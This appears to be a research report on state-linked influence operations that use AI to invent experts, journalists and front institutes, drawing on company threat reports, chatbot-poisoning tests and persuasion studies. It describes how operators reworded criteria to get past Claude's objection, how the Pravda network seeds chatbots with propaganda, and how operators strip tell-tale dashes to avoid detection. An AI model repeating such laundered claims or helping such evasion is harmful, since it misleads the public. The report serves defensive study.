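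In the operation GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran daily content through a station. The user chose the topics and talking points, and Claude wrote scripts and posts that sounded like a Central African journalist's. The user also got Russian material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime. Anthropic removed the account.

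The user also used Claude to manage the staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and it scored employees' articles to help decide whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The user also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user cited unnamed sources instead. Anthropic put the operation in Category 4 because the station broadcast its content every day and other local outlets carried it.

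The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Wagner. Its report *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reproduces two invoices, for April and May, for ordinary subscriptions costing a little over €20 each. The group traced them to Politology's coordinator in the country. One was made out to a former French embassy official whom Politology-linked media had been smearing since March. OpenAI found and suspended related ChatGPT accounts, which had mostly been used to translate and summarise press reviews.

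A station like this can start a story that other outlets pick up. On 29 May 2024 it published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American NGO, under a headline about the arrest of an American spy. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), this was the first in a wave of articles, at home and in neighbouring countries, that accused him of working for the CIA. The group says Politology's leaked documents contradict that accusation.

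Radio stations in the Central African Republic also featured experts, but these were real people. Ephrem Yalike-Ngonzo, a journalist who worked for the Russians before fleeing the country, supplied stations with "experts ready to support" the government and its Russian partners, according to *Russian Disinformation Methods in the Central African Republic*, published by PPLAAF, an organisation that protects African whistleblowers. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports that he paid station managers to feature these guests, who were also paid. Yalike-Ngonzo earned more from three articles at $50 each than from a usual month's salary. At those prices, a real local commentator costs little and, unlike an invented one, can come into the studio and take calls.

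### Paying for the page

Influence operations also pay newspapers to publish their articles. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) describes 1,431 pages of Politology's internal papers, which list payments of up to $600 to journalists and outlets in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. Spending on placed articles often exceeded $300,000 a month.

The €20 subscriptions are small by comparison. Even if a chatbot cut Politology's writing costs to nothing, the organisation would still have to pay nearly all of this bill. The papers should be read with some caution, since their authors take credit for other people's work and play down failures. Prices in an expense table are easier to believe than claims about effects, though an employee may have padded the prices too.

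The practice also occurs in rich countries. According to Meta, the campaign to promote Kirill Dmitriev in the United States put an article on a site called "Wall Street Publication" and then bought adverts to bring it readers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an invented expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose byline appeared on many long articles that a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote for African news sites. The articles criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States and praised Russia's role in Africa. How they got onto the sites is unknown. The user sometimes pasted in corrections in Russian from a manager. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a post at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's research database, and his photograph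 matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

His name appeared on 53 articles, in outlets including South Africa's Sunday Independent. "Alice Donovan" had just over half as many, and the seven journalists in "Bogus Bylines" averaged just over a quarter as many. But one of the operation's own Facebook Pages had only about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 4, entirely because of the news sites.

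### Accounts that already have followers

Social media posts can reach a large audience if the account is already popular. OpenAI found an unusually clear example in a network linked to Rybar, a Russian Telegram brand with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main channel. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt, and six of them later appeared on six different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 on an account with 827.

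OpenAI concludes that the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the AI text. That must be mostly right, since one prompt produced all six texts. But the larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, and its tweet got over 2,600 times as many views, so something else also helped, perhaps X's recommendations or a better tweet. A newly created expert persona starts with about as few followers as the smaller account, which had 827, or even fewer.

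Operators can also build an audience before they use it. Meta removed a network in France and Spain run by freelancers who were probably working for Russians. The network first advertised non-political patriotic content to people in France and several African countries, then mixed in political posts once it had followers. It spent about $21,400 on adverts and its Pages had about 184,200 followers, or roughly 12 cents per follower. The Burke Institute's network paid $16 per follower. Some of the first network's followers may have been fake or have come without adverts, but the gap is large, and few people want to follow an institute.

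### Testimony for the Human Rights Council

Official forums have small audiences, but the listeners are diplomats and the speeches go on record. Anthropic describes an operation, GTG-84002, that it links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation mainly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood and also dealt with the war in Sudan. The operator had Claude write complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council and told it not to mention the UAE in either speech.

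The operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation to make the text seem to come from independent local witnesses. The operation also created a front NGO that copied a real Swiss organisation's identity and published human rights reports written for the state. A witness's authority, unlike a professor's, rests on having been there. The audience has to trust that the words are the speaker's own, but a government's operator had written them.

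The case shows that an operator used AI to prepare false testimony, but it is unclear whether anyone delivered it. Anthropic's list of trends includes testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". But its detailed account of the case describes delivery only as the goal, and Anthropic says there that it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience. The detailed account deserves more weight, especially since Anthropic put the operation in Category 3 and noted that it had no proof of policy impact.

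The same operation also targeted real experts. It compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent specialists who report to the Human Rights Council, after they criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

### Has a state broadcaster presented an invented expert?

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no engagement from real people. The content reached the most real people when state media distributed it on FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television.

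This finding is plausible, but it rests mainly on the size of the outlets' existing audiences, because Anthropic has few figures for particular items. The list of media is also a little odd, because the only satellite and shortwave stations in the nine cases belong to the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which is an exile opposition movement and not a state. Anthropic put that operation in Category 2.

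One appearance on RT would put an invented analyst in front of more people than the Burke Institute's analysts ever reached, which implies that the broadcaster matters far more than the persona.

However, none of Anthropic's nine cases shows a state broadcaster presenting an AI-invented expert as a real person, and neither do the Burke Institute or Godsin cases. For now this is a projection. Several cases come close:

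- Chinese state media quoted "Wilson Edwards", who did not exist, but nothing suggests that AI created him.
- Godsin was invented and a model wrote many of the articles, but the outlets were ordinary news sites.
- An Iranian state body, the Bina Cultural Observatory, used Claude in a campaign that attributed false claims to the American research institutions CSIS, Brookings and RAND. It borrowed the names of real institutions and invented no analyst.
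- The exile opposition movement made AI avatars with Persian voices and hid the fact that they were synthetic, but they posed as ordinary Iranians.

State broadcasters have good reasons not to invent expert guests. Real outsiders with credentials are happy to appear, others will do it for a fee, and an invented guest would have to get through a live interview. The first case is more likely to be a fabricated quotation attributed to an invented expert in a caption or voiceover. Staff at these outlets already use a model to write captions and voiceovers, so adding the quotation would take one extra line.

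### What chatbots repeat

A chatbot can pick up a claim from a web search while preparing an answer or from its training data. A company can keep a site out of the search results by blocking it, but removing a claim learned in training is much harder because it may require retraining the model.

The "Pravda" network, also called Portal Kombat, is a set of sites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) notes that the network had targeted more than eighty countries and regions, largely through machine translation, and that Wikipedia pages and X posts cited it as a source. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, count nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was probably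 aimed mainly at AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming", after large language models.

Whether the tactic works depends on which test one reads.

| Test | What the testers asked | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, false claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Manchester and Bern, April 2025 | Four chatbots, 416 answers on Kremlin-linked claims | 5% |
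| NewsGuard, April 2026 | Claude only, 20 ordinary users' questions on pro-Kremlin claims | 15% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models, 3,000 answers on claims from one Russian front | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Two models, 128 answers each on topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports a figure of 33 per cent from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The Manchester and Bern test, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, was partly a reply to that figure. It makes the serious criticisms that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

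In the reply, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and repeated each one to allow for randomness. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but just four of those used the link to back the claim. The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search finds only unreliable ones.

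This explains most of the spread in the table. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects of this kind and counted contested claims as well as false ones, so its 70 per cent is close to a worst case. Demos, a British think tank, asked about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin created. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), 52 per cent of the answers refuted the stories outright and another 31 per cent used them without naming their source.

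In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe their study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They automated the testing because they thought earlier studies relied on too few questions. Leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than those studies suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin was pushing, and less still on general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

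This is the best available evidence on ordinary questions about the war, and it is reassuring. It is weaker evidence on the obscure questions that a propagandist would care about, and outside researchers don't know how often people ask those. Models are also hard to compare. Gemini supported false claims most often in the Manchester and Bern test, but the Russia-focused journal Riddle reports that it linked to propaganda outlets less than ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek in a test by ISD. The results can differ because a chatbot can repeat a story without linking to it, or link to a story to debunk it.

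NewsGuard's 2026 figure of 15 per cent for Claude comes from a test of 20 answers, three of which cited Russian state-affiliated sources. In seven earlier audits, Claude cited such sources 4 per cent of the time. If that rate had not changed, three or more such answers in 20 would still occur by chance about one time in 23, and more often if the same false claim could lead to two of them. Claude probably did get worse, but the test is too small to show by how much.

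One of those answers shows the whole laundering process. Operation Overload, the network that clones professors, fabricated a Human Rights Watch report that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross the river Tisza to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites spread it. When a tester asked Claude for more details, it confirmed the figure and linked to a Pravda page and an RT article. The RT article actually gave a total of 45 deaths in the river, which was accurate when it was published in 2024. A user who glanced at the answer would have seen a claim attributed to a respected human rights organisation, with links to two sources.

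There is less evidence that Pravda's content has entered the models themselves. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, though each monthly release contains around 2 billion items. DFRLab also gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1, the first sentence of an RT article about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab's view that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew" future models is therefore a forecast, and it may be wrong if developers filter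 their data.

Articles that criticise the Pravda network can help it a little. Marc Faddoul, director of the non-profit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that these articles link to the network's sites, and that search engines may count those links in the sites' favour.

An invented expert creates a data void, because reliable sources have published nothing about him. A chatbot that searches for "Dr Manuel Godsin" may therefore find little except his biography and his 53 articles. The tests in the table measured whether chatbots repeat false stories, not how often they present invented experts as real.

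## What company threat reports show and what they miss

OpenAI investigated "Dr Manuel Godsin" after a lead from Meta. Much of what the public knows about AI-made experts comes from similar investigations, in which a company finds people misusing its service, bans them and publishes a threat report. But the companies choose what to publish, and each sees only part of an operation.

### Who reports and what they can see

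Five American companies do most of the reporting. OpenAI started in February 2024, published a general update every four months from October 2024 to February 2026, and published reports on particular campaigns in June, August and October 2026. Meta has reported since 2017 and used to do so every quarter, but its August 2026 edition covers half a year. Anthropic reports less regularly. Google publishes a quarterly bulletin listing the YouTube channels and other accounts it removes. Microsoft publishes an annual security report and occasional reports on particular groups.

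OpenAI and Anthropic can read an operator's prompts, which show what the operator wanted, in which language, and sometimes who was giving the orders, but they often can't tell what happened to the answers. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI said that it doesn't always know how people distribute what its products generate. Meta can see which accounts posted, who ran them, what they spent on adverts and how many people followed them, but not how the operators wrote the posts, unless they used Meta's own AI. Microsoft and Google sell security services, so they also see network traffic and the websites behind an operation.

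Reports from several companies together gave a fuller picture of an Iranian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2035. Microsoft had already reported some of its websites. OpenAI (2024) then found the ChatGPT accounts used to write articles for five sites and comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram, which connected the websites to the social media posts for the first time. When OpenAI shared this, Meta recognised the Instagram account as part of an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022. A few months later, OpenAI found one ChatGPT account being used to write for both Storm-2035 and another Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media. Analysts had treated the two as separate, according to OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025).

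### Fifteen false experts and journalists

The table lists cases from 2024 to 2026 in which a company caught someone posing as an expert, a journalist or a research body. Companies often establish only which country the operators worked from, so a country's name in the table doesn't mean that its government gave the orders. The table omits fake news sites without invented authors, because so many operations run one. It also omits two OpenAI cases, "Sponsored Discontent" and "Trolling Stone", in which the bylines may have belonged to real people. A contractor in Pakistan helped run "Trolling Stone", a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina.

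| Date | Company | Operators | False identity | What AI did | Breakout category | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | China | Journalists and analysts who wrote to targets privately | Wrote and translated messages | Not known | Not known |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | China | Staff of a consultancy, Nimbus Hub | Drafted emails offering paid consulting | Not rated | Not known |
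| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Russia | "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Wrote articles and posts | Low 4 | Lead from Meta |
| Mar 2026 | Meta | Iran | Political scientist and others, for Americans | Portraits | Not rated | Not known |
| Mar 2026 | Meta | Pakistan | Journalists and activists | Text, video, choice of targets | Not rated | Not known |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Turkey | Bylines on "Malaysia Pulse" | Rewrote news stories | 2 | Not known |
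| 2026 | Anthropic | France | Journalists on about 70 sites | Helped produce articles | Not known | Not known |
| 2026 | Anthropic | United Arab Emirates | Human rights organisation | Wrote testimony | 3 | Not known |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI, Meta | Russia | Burke Institute and its analysts | Posts, portraits, video | Low 3 | OpenAI followed social media posts, then told Meta |
| Aug 2026 | Meta | Iran | Researchers and nurses, for Africans | Graphics | Not rated | Account behaviour and technical traces |
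| Aug 2026 | Meta | Ukraine and Bulgaria | Journalists on local news sites | Wrote articles | Not rated | Account behaviour and technical traces |
| Aug 2026 | Meta | Russia | Polling institute for Moldova | Not specified | Not rated | GLOBSEC reported the institute first |
| Aug 2026 | Meta | Russia | Opinion research pages | Not specified | Not rated | Account behaviour and technical traces |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Russia | "Mia Clark" and her research centre | Internal reports, some forgeries | 5 | Not known |
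| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Iran | Seven journalists | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | 4 (comments 2) | Not known |

Seven of the 15 cases involved fake journalists and six involved a fake organisation, with the Burke Institute counted in both groups. AI wrote or edited text in at least 11 cases and made faces or video in at least three. None of the cases dates from 2024, and only one dates from 2025. Operators may have become more ambitious, but companies may also have started to describe personas in more detail. The table probably misses a few cases.

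The operators worked from Russia in five cases, Iran in three and China in two. The order is the same in Meta's totals since it began reporting, with 53 Russian, 41 Iranian and 14 Chinese networks. These may be the most active countries, or investigators may keep finding what they already know how to look for.

The network from Ukraine and Bulgaria supported Ukraine and attacked politicians it considered pro-Russian. It gave invented reporters their own social media accounts and used language models to write ordinary articles to surround the political ones. Meta traced it to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria but named no sponsor. The network misled readers using much the same method as the pro-Russian operations.

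Only six of the 15 operations have a known Breakout category: one is in Category 2, two are in Category 3, two are in Category 4 and one is in Category 5. Meta gave no categories in its August report. It is not known how the companies first noticed nine of the 15 operations, which is probably what other investigators would most like to learn.

### Has AI widened their reach?

In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. It rated none of them above Category 2 and said its services did not appear to have meaningfully increased their audience. In October 2026 it put the Russian operation "Dark Clark" in Category 5 and the Iranian journalists' articles in Category 4.

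OpenAI's ratings between those dates don't climb steadily, which weakens the case that AI had started to work for propagandists. OpenAI rated Storm-2035 at the low end of Category 2 in early 2025. Later that year OpenAI (2025) put it in Category 1, because its typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes. In February 2026 OpenAI rated two operations at the low end of Category 4 and one at the top of Category 3. In June it put a Chinese campaign about American data centres in Category 1, and in August it rated the Burke Institute at the low end of Category 3.

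OpenAI's 2024 statement also concerned what caused the operations' reach, so a larger audience doesn't refute it unless AI brought the audience. Most of Dark Clark's reach came from a forged email to schools, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI mostly did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. The Iranian articles are a better counterexample. If editors accepted them partly because ChatGPT had fixed the English, then AI did bring the operation readers it would otherwise have lacked. The 2024 finding therefore still seems to hold for Dark Clark, which spread furthest, but probably not for the Iranian operation, which came second.

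### When every network uses AI

Meta's August 2026 report describes about a dozen covert networks in detail. Meta found some form of generative AI in every one, though a single generated profile photograph is enough for a network to count.

At the other extreme, an Israeli company that probably worked for several clients connected an AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote relevant comments under the company's own posts to make them look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts from the network, which had spent only about $100 on adverts. The Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers, though the company could presumably have faked those too.

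Nearly all of the newest networks use AI, so researchers have no comparison group for testing whether it attracts more readers. Evidence about AI's effect has to come from earlier operations or from experiments. Researchers also learn very little about an operation from the fact that it used AI, because that no longer distinguishes it from most others.

### Newspapers against fake accounts

The table gives limited support to OpenAI's observation, also reported by NPR, that stories placed in established media reach more people than fake accounts do. All three cases in Category 4 or 5 placed material in outlets run by other people, and none of the three rated lower is known to have done so.

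Part of this agreement is true by definition, because Category 4 is reserved for operations whose content mainstream media carry. The categories also don't measure audience size. OpenAI kept the Rybar network in Category 3 despite its large social media following, because no mainstream outlet picked up its content. Godsin is in Category 4, but nobody has published how many people read his articles.

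OpenAI's finding is probably right about new fake accounts, but it is weaker for accounts that already have hundreds of thousands of followers. Those accounts can easily reach more people than a small newspaper, although their readers may trust them less.

### Operators who use other models

A developer can only report on people who use its models. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

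The user's reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on the operators' own equipment, where no provider can read the prompts. OpenAI learned this from a single account it banned, whose owner had asked for help with the reports.

Smaller operators mix models too. The user who wrote as Godsin worked with images from Google's Gemini, and the Russian marketing operation "Stop News" made videos with other companies' tools, according to OpenAI. Each developer may therefore see only one stage of the work and underestimate the rest. The reports probably overrepresent contractors and careless employees, and they are a poor guide to the most capable states, which have the money and staff to run their own models.

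### What the companies have reason to leave out

By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including fraud and hacking groups. That figure doesn't show how many others it investigated but didn't report. A company may withhold a case for good reasons, such as weak evidence or a police investigation, but it may also choose to publish cases that serve its interests.

OpenAI's report on the June 2026 data centre case, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if Americans think that opposition to them comes from Beijing. Yet it put the campaign in Category 1, according to Sharp's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026). A campaign with so few readers can't explain why many Americans object to data centres,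 so OpenAI's own rating undercuts the idea that Beijing is behind the opposition.

Outsiders are more likely than a company to report cases that embarrass it. In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described an email from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter, to an advocacy group that campaigns on AI. Model Republic could find no such reporter at the site he claimed to write for, which had published articles attacking critics of the AI industry. It alleges links between the site and a firm at the centre of OpenAI's political spending. No state was involved, and the links remain an allegation, but if they are real, OpenAI would have had little wish to report the case itself.

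None of the 15 cases in the table was traced to the United States, where all five companies have their headquarters. American companies do sometimes report on their own country's operations, as Meta did in 2022 when it named people associated with the US military. But it was an outside researcher, Renée DiResta, who brought the newer Pentagon-linked news sites to public attention.

### Boasts to the boss

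Many of the richest details in threat reports come from documents that operators wrote for their superiors. Operators can exaggerate in these documents, as the Dark Clark team did, because their superiors can't easily check whether the operators were behind a story in Peru.

Sales pitches are also unreliable evidence of what an operation did. A user connected to Rybar asked ChatGPT to edit plans for covert election interference in Africa, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project. OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground, which could mean that the plans were never carried out or that the activity went undetected.

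OpenAI checks operators' claims by looking for public traces of what they describe. For the Takaichi campaign, it found the hashtag the user had mentioned on videos with single-digit views and on cartoons, the most popular of which had 108 views. The method is sensible but works much better for public posts than for private pressure. The same user also claimed to have harassed dissidents and their families, and much of that would leave no public trace.

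### The successes nobody caught

Few of the false experts in threat reports have fooled many people. Either few ever do, or the companies miss the ones that succeed.

Company reports can understate or overstate how often false experts succeed, depending on which ones companies catch. In a hypothetical case, operators run 100 false experts, of whom 20 fool a lot of people and 80 don't. If companies catch half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes, their reports will describe 40 failures and 2 successes, so the success rate will appear to be 5 per cent instead of 20. If success attracts attention, and companies catch nine in ten of the successes and still half of the failures, the reports will describe 18 successes and 40 failures, and the apparent rate will be 31 per cent.

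The bias in company threat reports depends on how companies find operations. Reporters and editors usually become suspicious because something looks wrong, so they are likely to miss the most convincing personas. An AI developer can detect even those personas by reading the operators' prompts. Schools in Lima believed the forged letter, but OpenAI could still see the scheme because the operators had described it to ChatGPT. Meta looks at how accounts behave, which should also work however convincing a persona is.

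That is an advantage over older evidence, but some bias remains. A team careful enough to build a believable expert may also be careful enough not to discuss him with an American chatbot. Meta bases its confidence in its methods on the networks they caught, which can't show how many they missed. So the reports probably understate how often false experts succeed, though nobody can say by how much.

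### Why the reports are still worth trusting

The companies are most believable on specific facts. OpenAI can match a text in a user's account to the same text online, as it did with six of the seven tweets from a single Rybar prompt, and such a match is practically impossible by coincidence. In the Burke Institute case, Meta found AI-generated analysts that OpenAI had not described, although it was working from OpenAI's information. Outsiders can check as well, as Fortune (2026) did with the institute's list of experts and NBC News did with the Iranian journalists' articles.

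Publishing also carries a reputational risk for AI developers, because each report is an admission that propagandists found the company's product useful. The reports also advertise the company's vigilance, which offsets some of that risk, but a company that wanted only good publicity probably would not have published a Category 5 case.

Companies' general claims need more care than their claims about specific cases. A company that says AI made little difference, or that its detection methods still work, is judging its own product or staff on evidence that only it can see in full. A reader can reasonably accept that a Russian user wrote articles under Godsin's name and still doubt any conclusion about how common such personas are.

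### A routine for AI developers

Jessica Brandt, who ran the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, wants AI developers to report on threats as routinely as social media companies came to do. She argues that this would build a public record, give researchers and journalists leads, and let companies act on each other's findings.

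OpenAI exposed an operation it called "A2Z" in 2024. The following year, Anthropic reported on an influence operation in enough detail for OpenAI to recognise the same actor, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Without Anthropic's report, the two cases would have looked like the work of separate groups.

OpenAI already publishes often, so a common format would improve its reports more than a fixed timetable would. Each company could give the same basic facts for every case: how it first noticed the operation, how confident it is about who was behind it, what the AI produced, and a Breakout category with the evidence for it. That would fill most of the gaps in the table. Companies could also publish the number of operations they investigated but did not describe. This figure would probably be the most valuable addition, because outsiders cannot currently tell whether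 15 false experts are nearly all that the companies found or a small sample. A timetable would still help with less regular publishers and make it harder for any company to save a case for a politically convenient week.

Many operators ask for things that are innocent on their own, such as a translation or help with a website. For this reason, OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single prompts. Any such method will sometimes catch a genuine freelancer who uses a VPN and has strong views on Israel. The public doesn't know how often this happens, though the companies could report it.

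Operators may also learn from detailed reports what to avoid. For months people online had treated the long dash as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI then caught a fraud network removing it, and later found the user behind Godsin asking for text without it. In one article on a Ghanaian site, somebody had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence. The operators seem to have learned to do this from general discussion, not from threat reports, but they would presumably read those too. This risk is a good reason to withhold the technical details of a detection method, but a much weaker reason to withhold an entry as broad as "lead from another company", from which an operator would learn almost nothing.

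## Whether expert credentials make a message more persuasive

Threat reports document 53 articles published under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", but not whether they changed any reader's mind or whether his invented doctorate helped. Such an article could persuade because a language model produced a good argument, or because readers trust people with doctorates. Researchers can separate these effects by showing people the same text under different names. Their experiments suggest that most of the persuasive effect comes from the text, and that a credential adds little for someone who is already reading.

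### One message, three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, arguing for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and a third group was told nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

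Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The human expert label raised it 1.04 points more than the AI label, which raised it 0.11 points more than no label, so the human expert label was about 1.15 points ahead of no label. The 1.04 and 0.11 point gaps are both small enough to be chance. About nine in ten or more participants in each labelled group believed the label, so participants hadn't ignored the labels.

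The experiment may still understate how much a credential adds to a message's persuasiveness. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of about 3 points, so it could easily miss one of 1 or 2. They had also prompted GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, so even readers who saw no label read messages that cited experts. And "a policy expert" is a less detailed credential than Godsin's, which included a name, a university and a post at an institute.

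Some studies have found that labels matter more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels biased people's trust in an argument and their overall rating of it, even among frequent users of AI. But both results concern how people rated arguments, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that a high rating doesn't always mean people changed their views.

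An author can also sound like an expert without claiming to be one. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people judged financial advice that varied in style but kept the same facts, figures and recommendation. They rated the style of a certified financial planner above that of an AI assistant on 9 of 10 measures, and on 8 of 10 when they weren't told the source. Operators can get a professional tone from a language model for almost nothing, but given these ratings, they would have to ask for a style other than the AI assistant's.

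### Credible sources against dubious ones

Psychologists have studied source credibility at least since Hovland and Weiss (1951) compared the same material from sources of high and low credibility. In *The Effects of Source Credibility*, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) combined 53 such studies with 4,502 participants. They measured the credible source's advantage in standard deviations, which makes studies that used different scales comparable.

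The credible source was 0.35 standard deviations more persuasive on average, so a typical person who heard from it was more persuaded than about 64 per cent of those who heard from the dubious one. About two weeks later the advantage had shrunk to 0.21. It was largest, at 0.75, when people had no opinion on the subject and knew little about it, and smallest, at 0.24, when they had an opinion and knew a lot about it.

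An invented analyst should therefore gain most from a false title when writing about a subject that readers have never thought about. For example, the title should help a column on Moldova's constitution more than one on a war that readers have been arguing about for months.

These studies always compared a credible source with a bad one, such as a Princeton professor with a high school class. Part of the gap arises because people discount what the bad source says. Without an invented expert, an operator would usually use an unknown name or none, so the advantage of inventing one is probably smaller than 0.35.

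Hovland and Weiss also discuss the "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more persuasive with time. One explanation is that people at first discount a claim because they suspect the speaker's motives, then remember the claim but forget the speaker. If this applies to personas, a reader who learns that an analyst was fake could dismiss his article at first but partly believe it a month later. There don't seem to be any experiments on exposed personas that would settle this.

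### An invented news outlet

The experiment closest to a front institute used a fictional news outlet called "24hr Nation". Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, showed its logo to 2,497 Americans. They then told some participants that the outlet had won an award for independent journalism and, in a later survey, that it met all nine of a watchdog's standards. They told others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award" and severely violated basic standards. The rest saw only the name and logo.

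This changed how much people trusted the outlet. The bad reviews cut trust by about half a point on a five-point scale, and both versions still had about half their effect six days later. Fabricated awards and ratings are easy to make, so backstopping a front institute probably does raise trust in it.

Trust in an outlet didn't reliably lead readers to agree with its articles. When participants read an opinion piece in favour of paying companies' staff for lost hours during the pandemic, the outlet's reputation made no detectable difference. On guns and trade, a good reputation seemed to make the conservative articles more persuasive. Readers who had seen the good reviews moved 0.34 points towards gun rights on a combined index of gun attitudes, and 0.38 points towards protectionism on a five-point scale, while those who had seen only the logo moved slightly the other way. The gun result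 weakened when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The protectionist article was also more persuasive when the outlet had terrible reviews than when it had none. The researchers suggest that hearing more about an outlet may have made it familiar, which would help anyone running a sham institute.

### Fake experts and climate change

Companies and campaigners used fake experts long before language models. These were often real people who lacked expertise in the relevant subject. Lucky Strike once advertised that 20,679 physicians found its cigarettes "less irritating". More than 31,000 people with science degrees have signed the Oregon Petition, which denies that humans are disrupting the climate, but over 99 per cent of them have no expertise in climate science.

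Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested the petition on 392 Americans. Participants who had read about it estimated on average that 44.5 per cent of climate scientists agreed that humans cause global warming, compared with 54.5 per cent among those who hadn't. Reading about it barely changed their support for climate policy or their own acceptance of the science. This fits the other experiments, which also suggest that a title or a signature can change what people think about experts more easily than what they think about the issue.

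The experiment doesn't show how much of the 10 points came from the degrees. The petition also had a very large number of signatories and an argument that no consensus exists, and no group read the same argument without the signatories.

Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated the experiment with 629 people in Germany and found hardly any effect. Most participants had university degrees and already firmly accepted climate science, so the petition may have had few people to persuade. An operator who targets doubters could expect a larger effect than the study found.

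### Warning people in advance

Readers might resist a fake expert if they are told about the trick beforehand. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. Before showing participants the petition, Cook and colleagues had some of them read about the cigarette advertisement and similar tactics in the climate debate. The text never mentioned the petition. These participants estimated the consensus at 51.6 per cent, recovering most of the lost 10 points.

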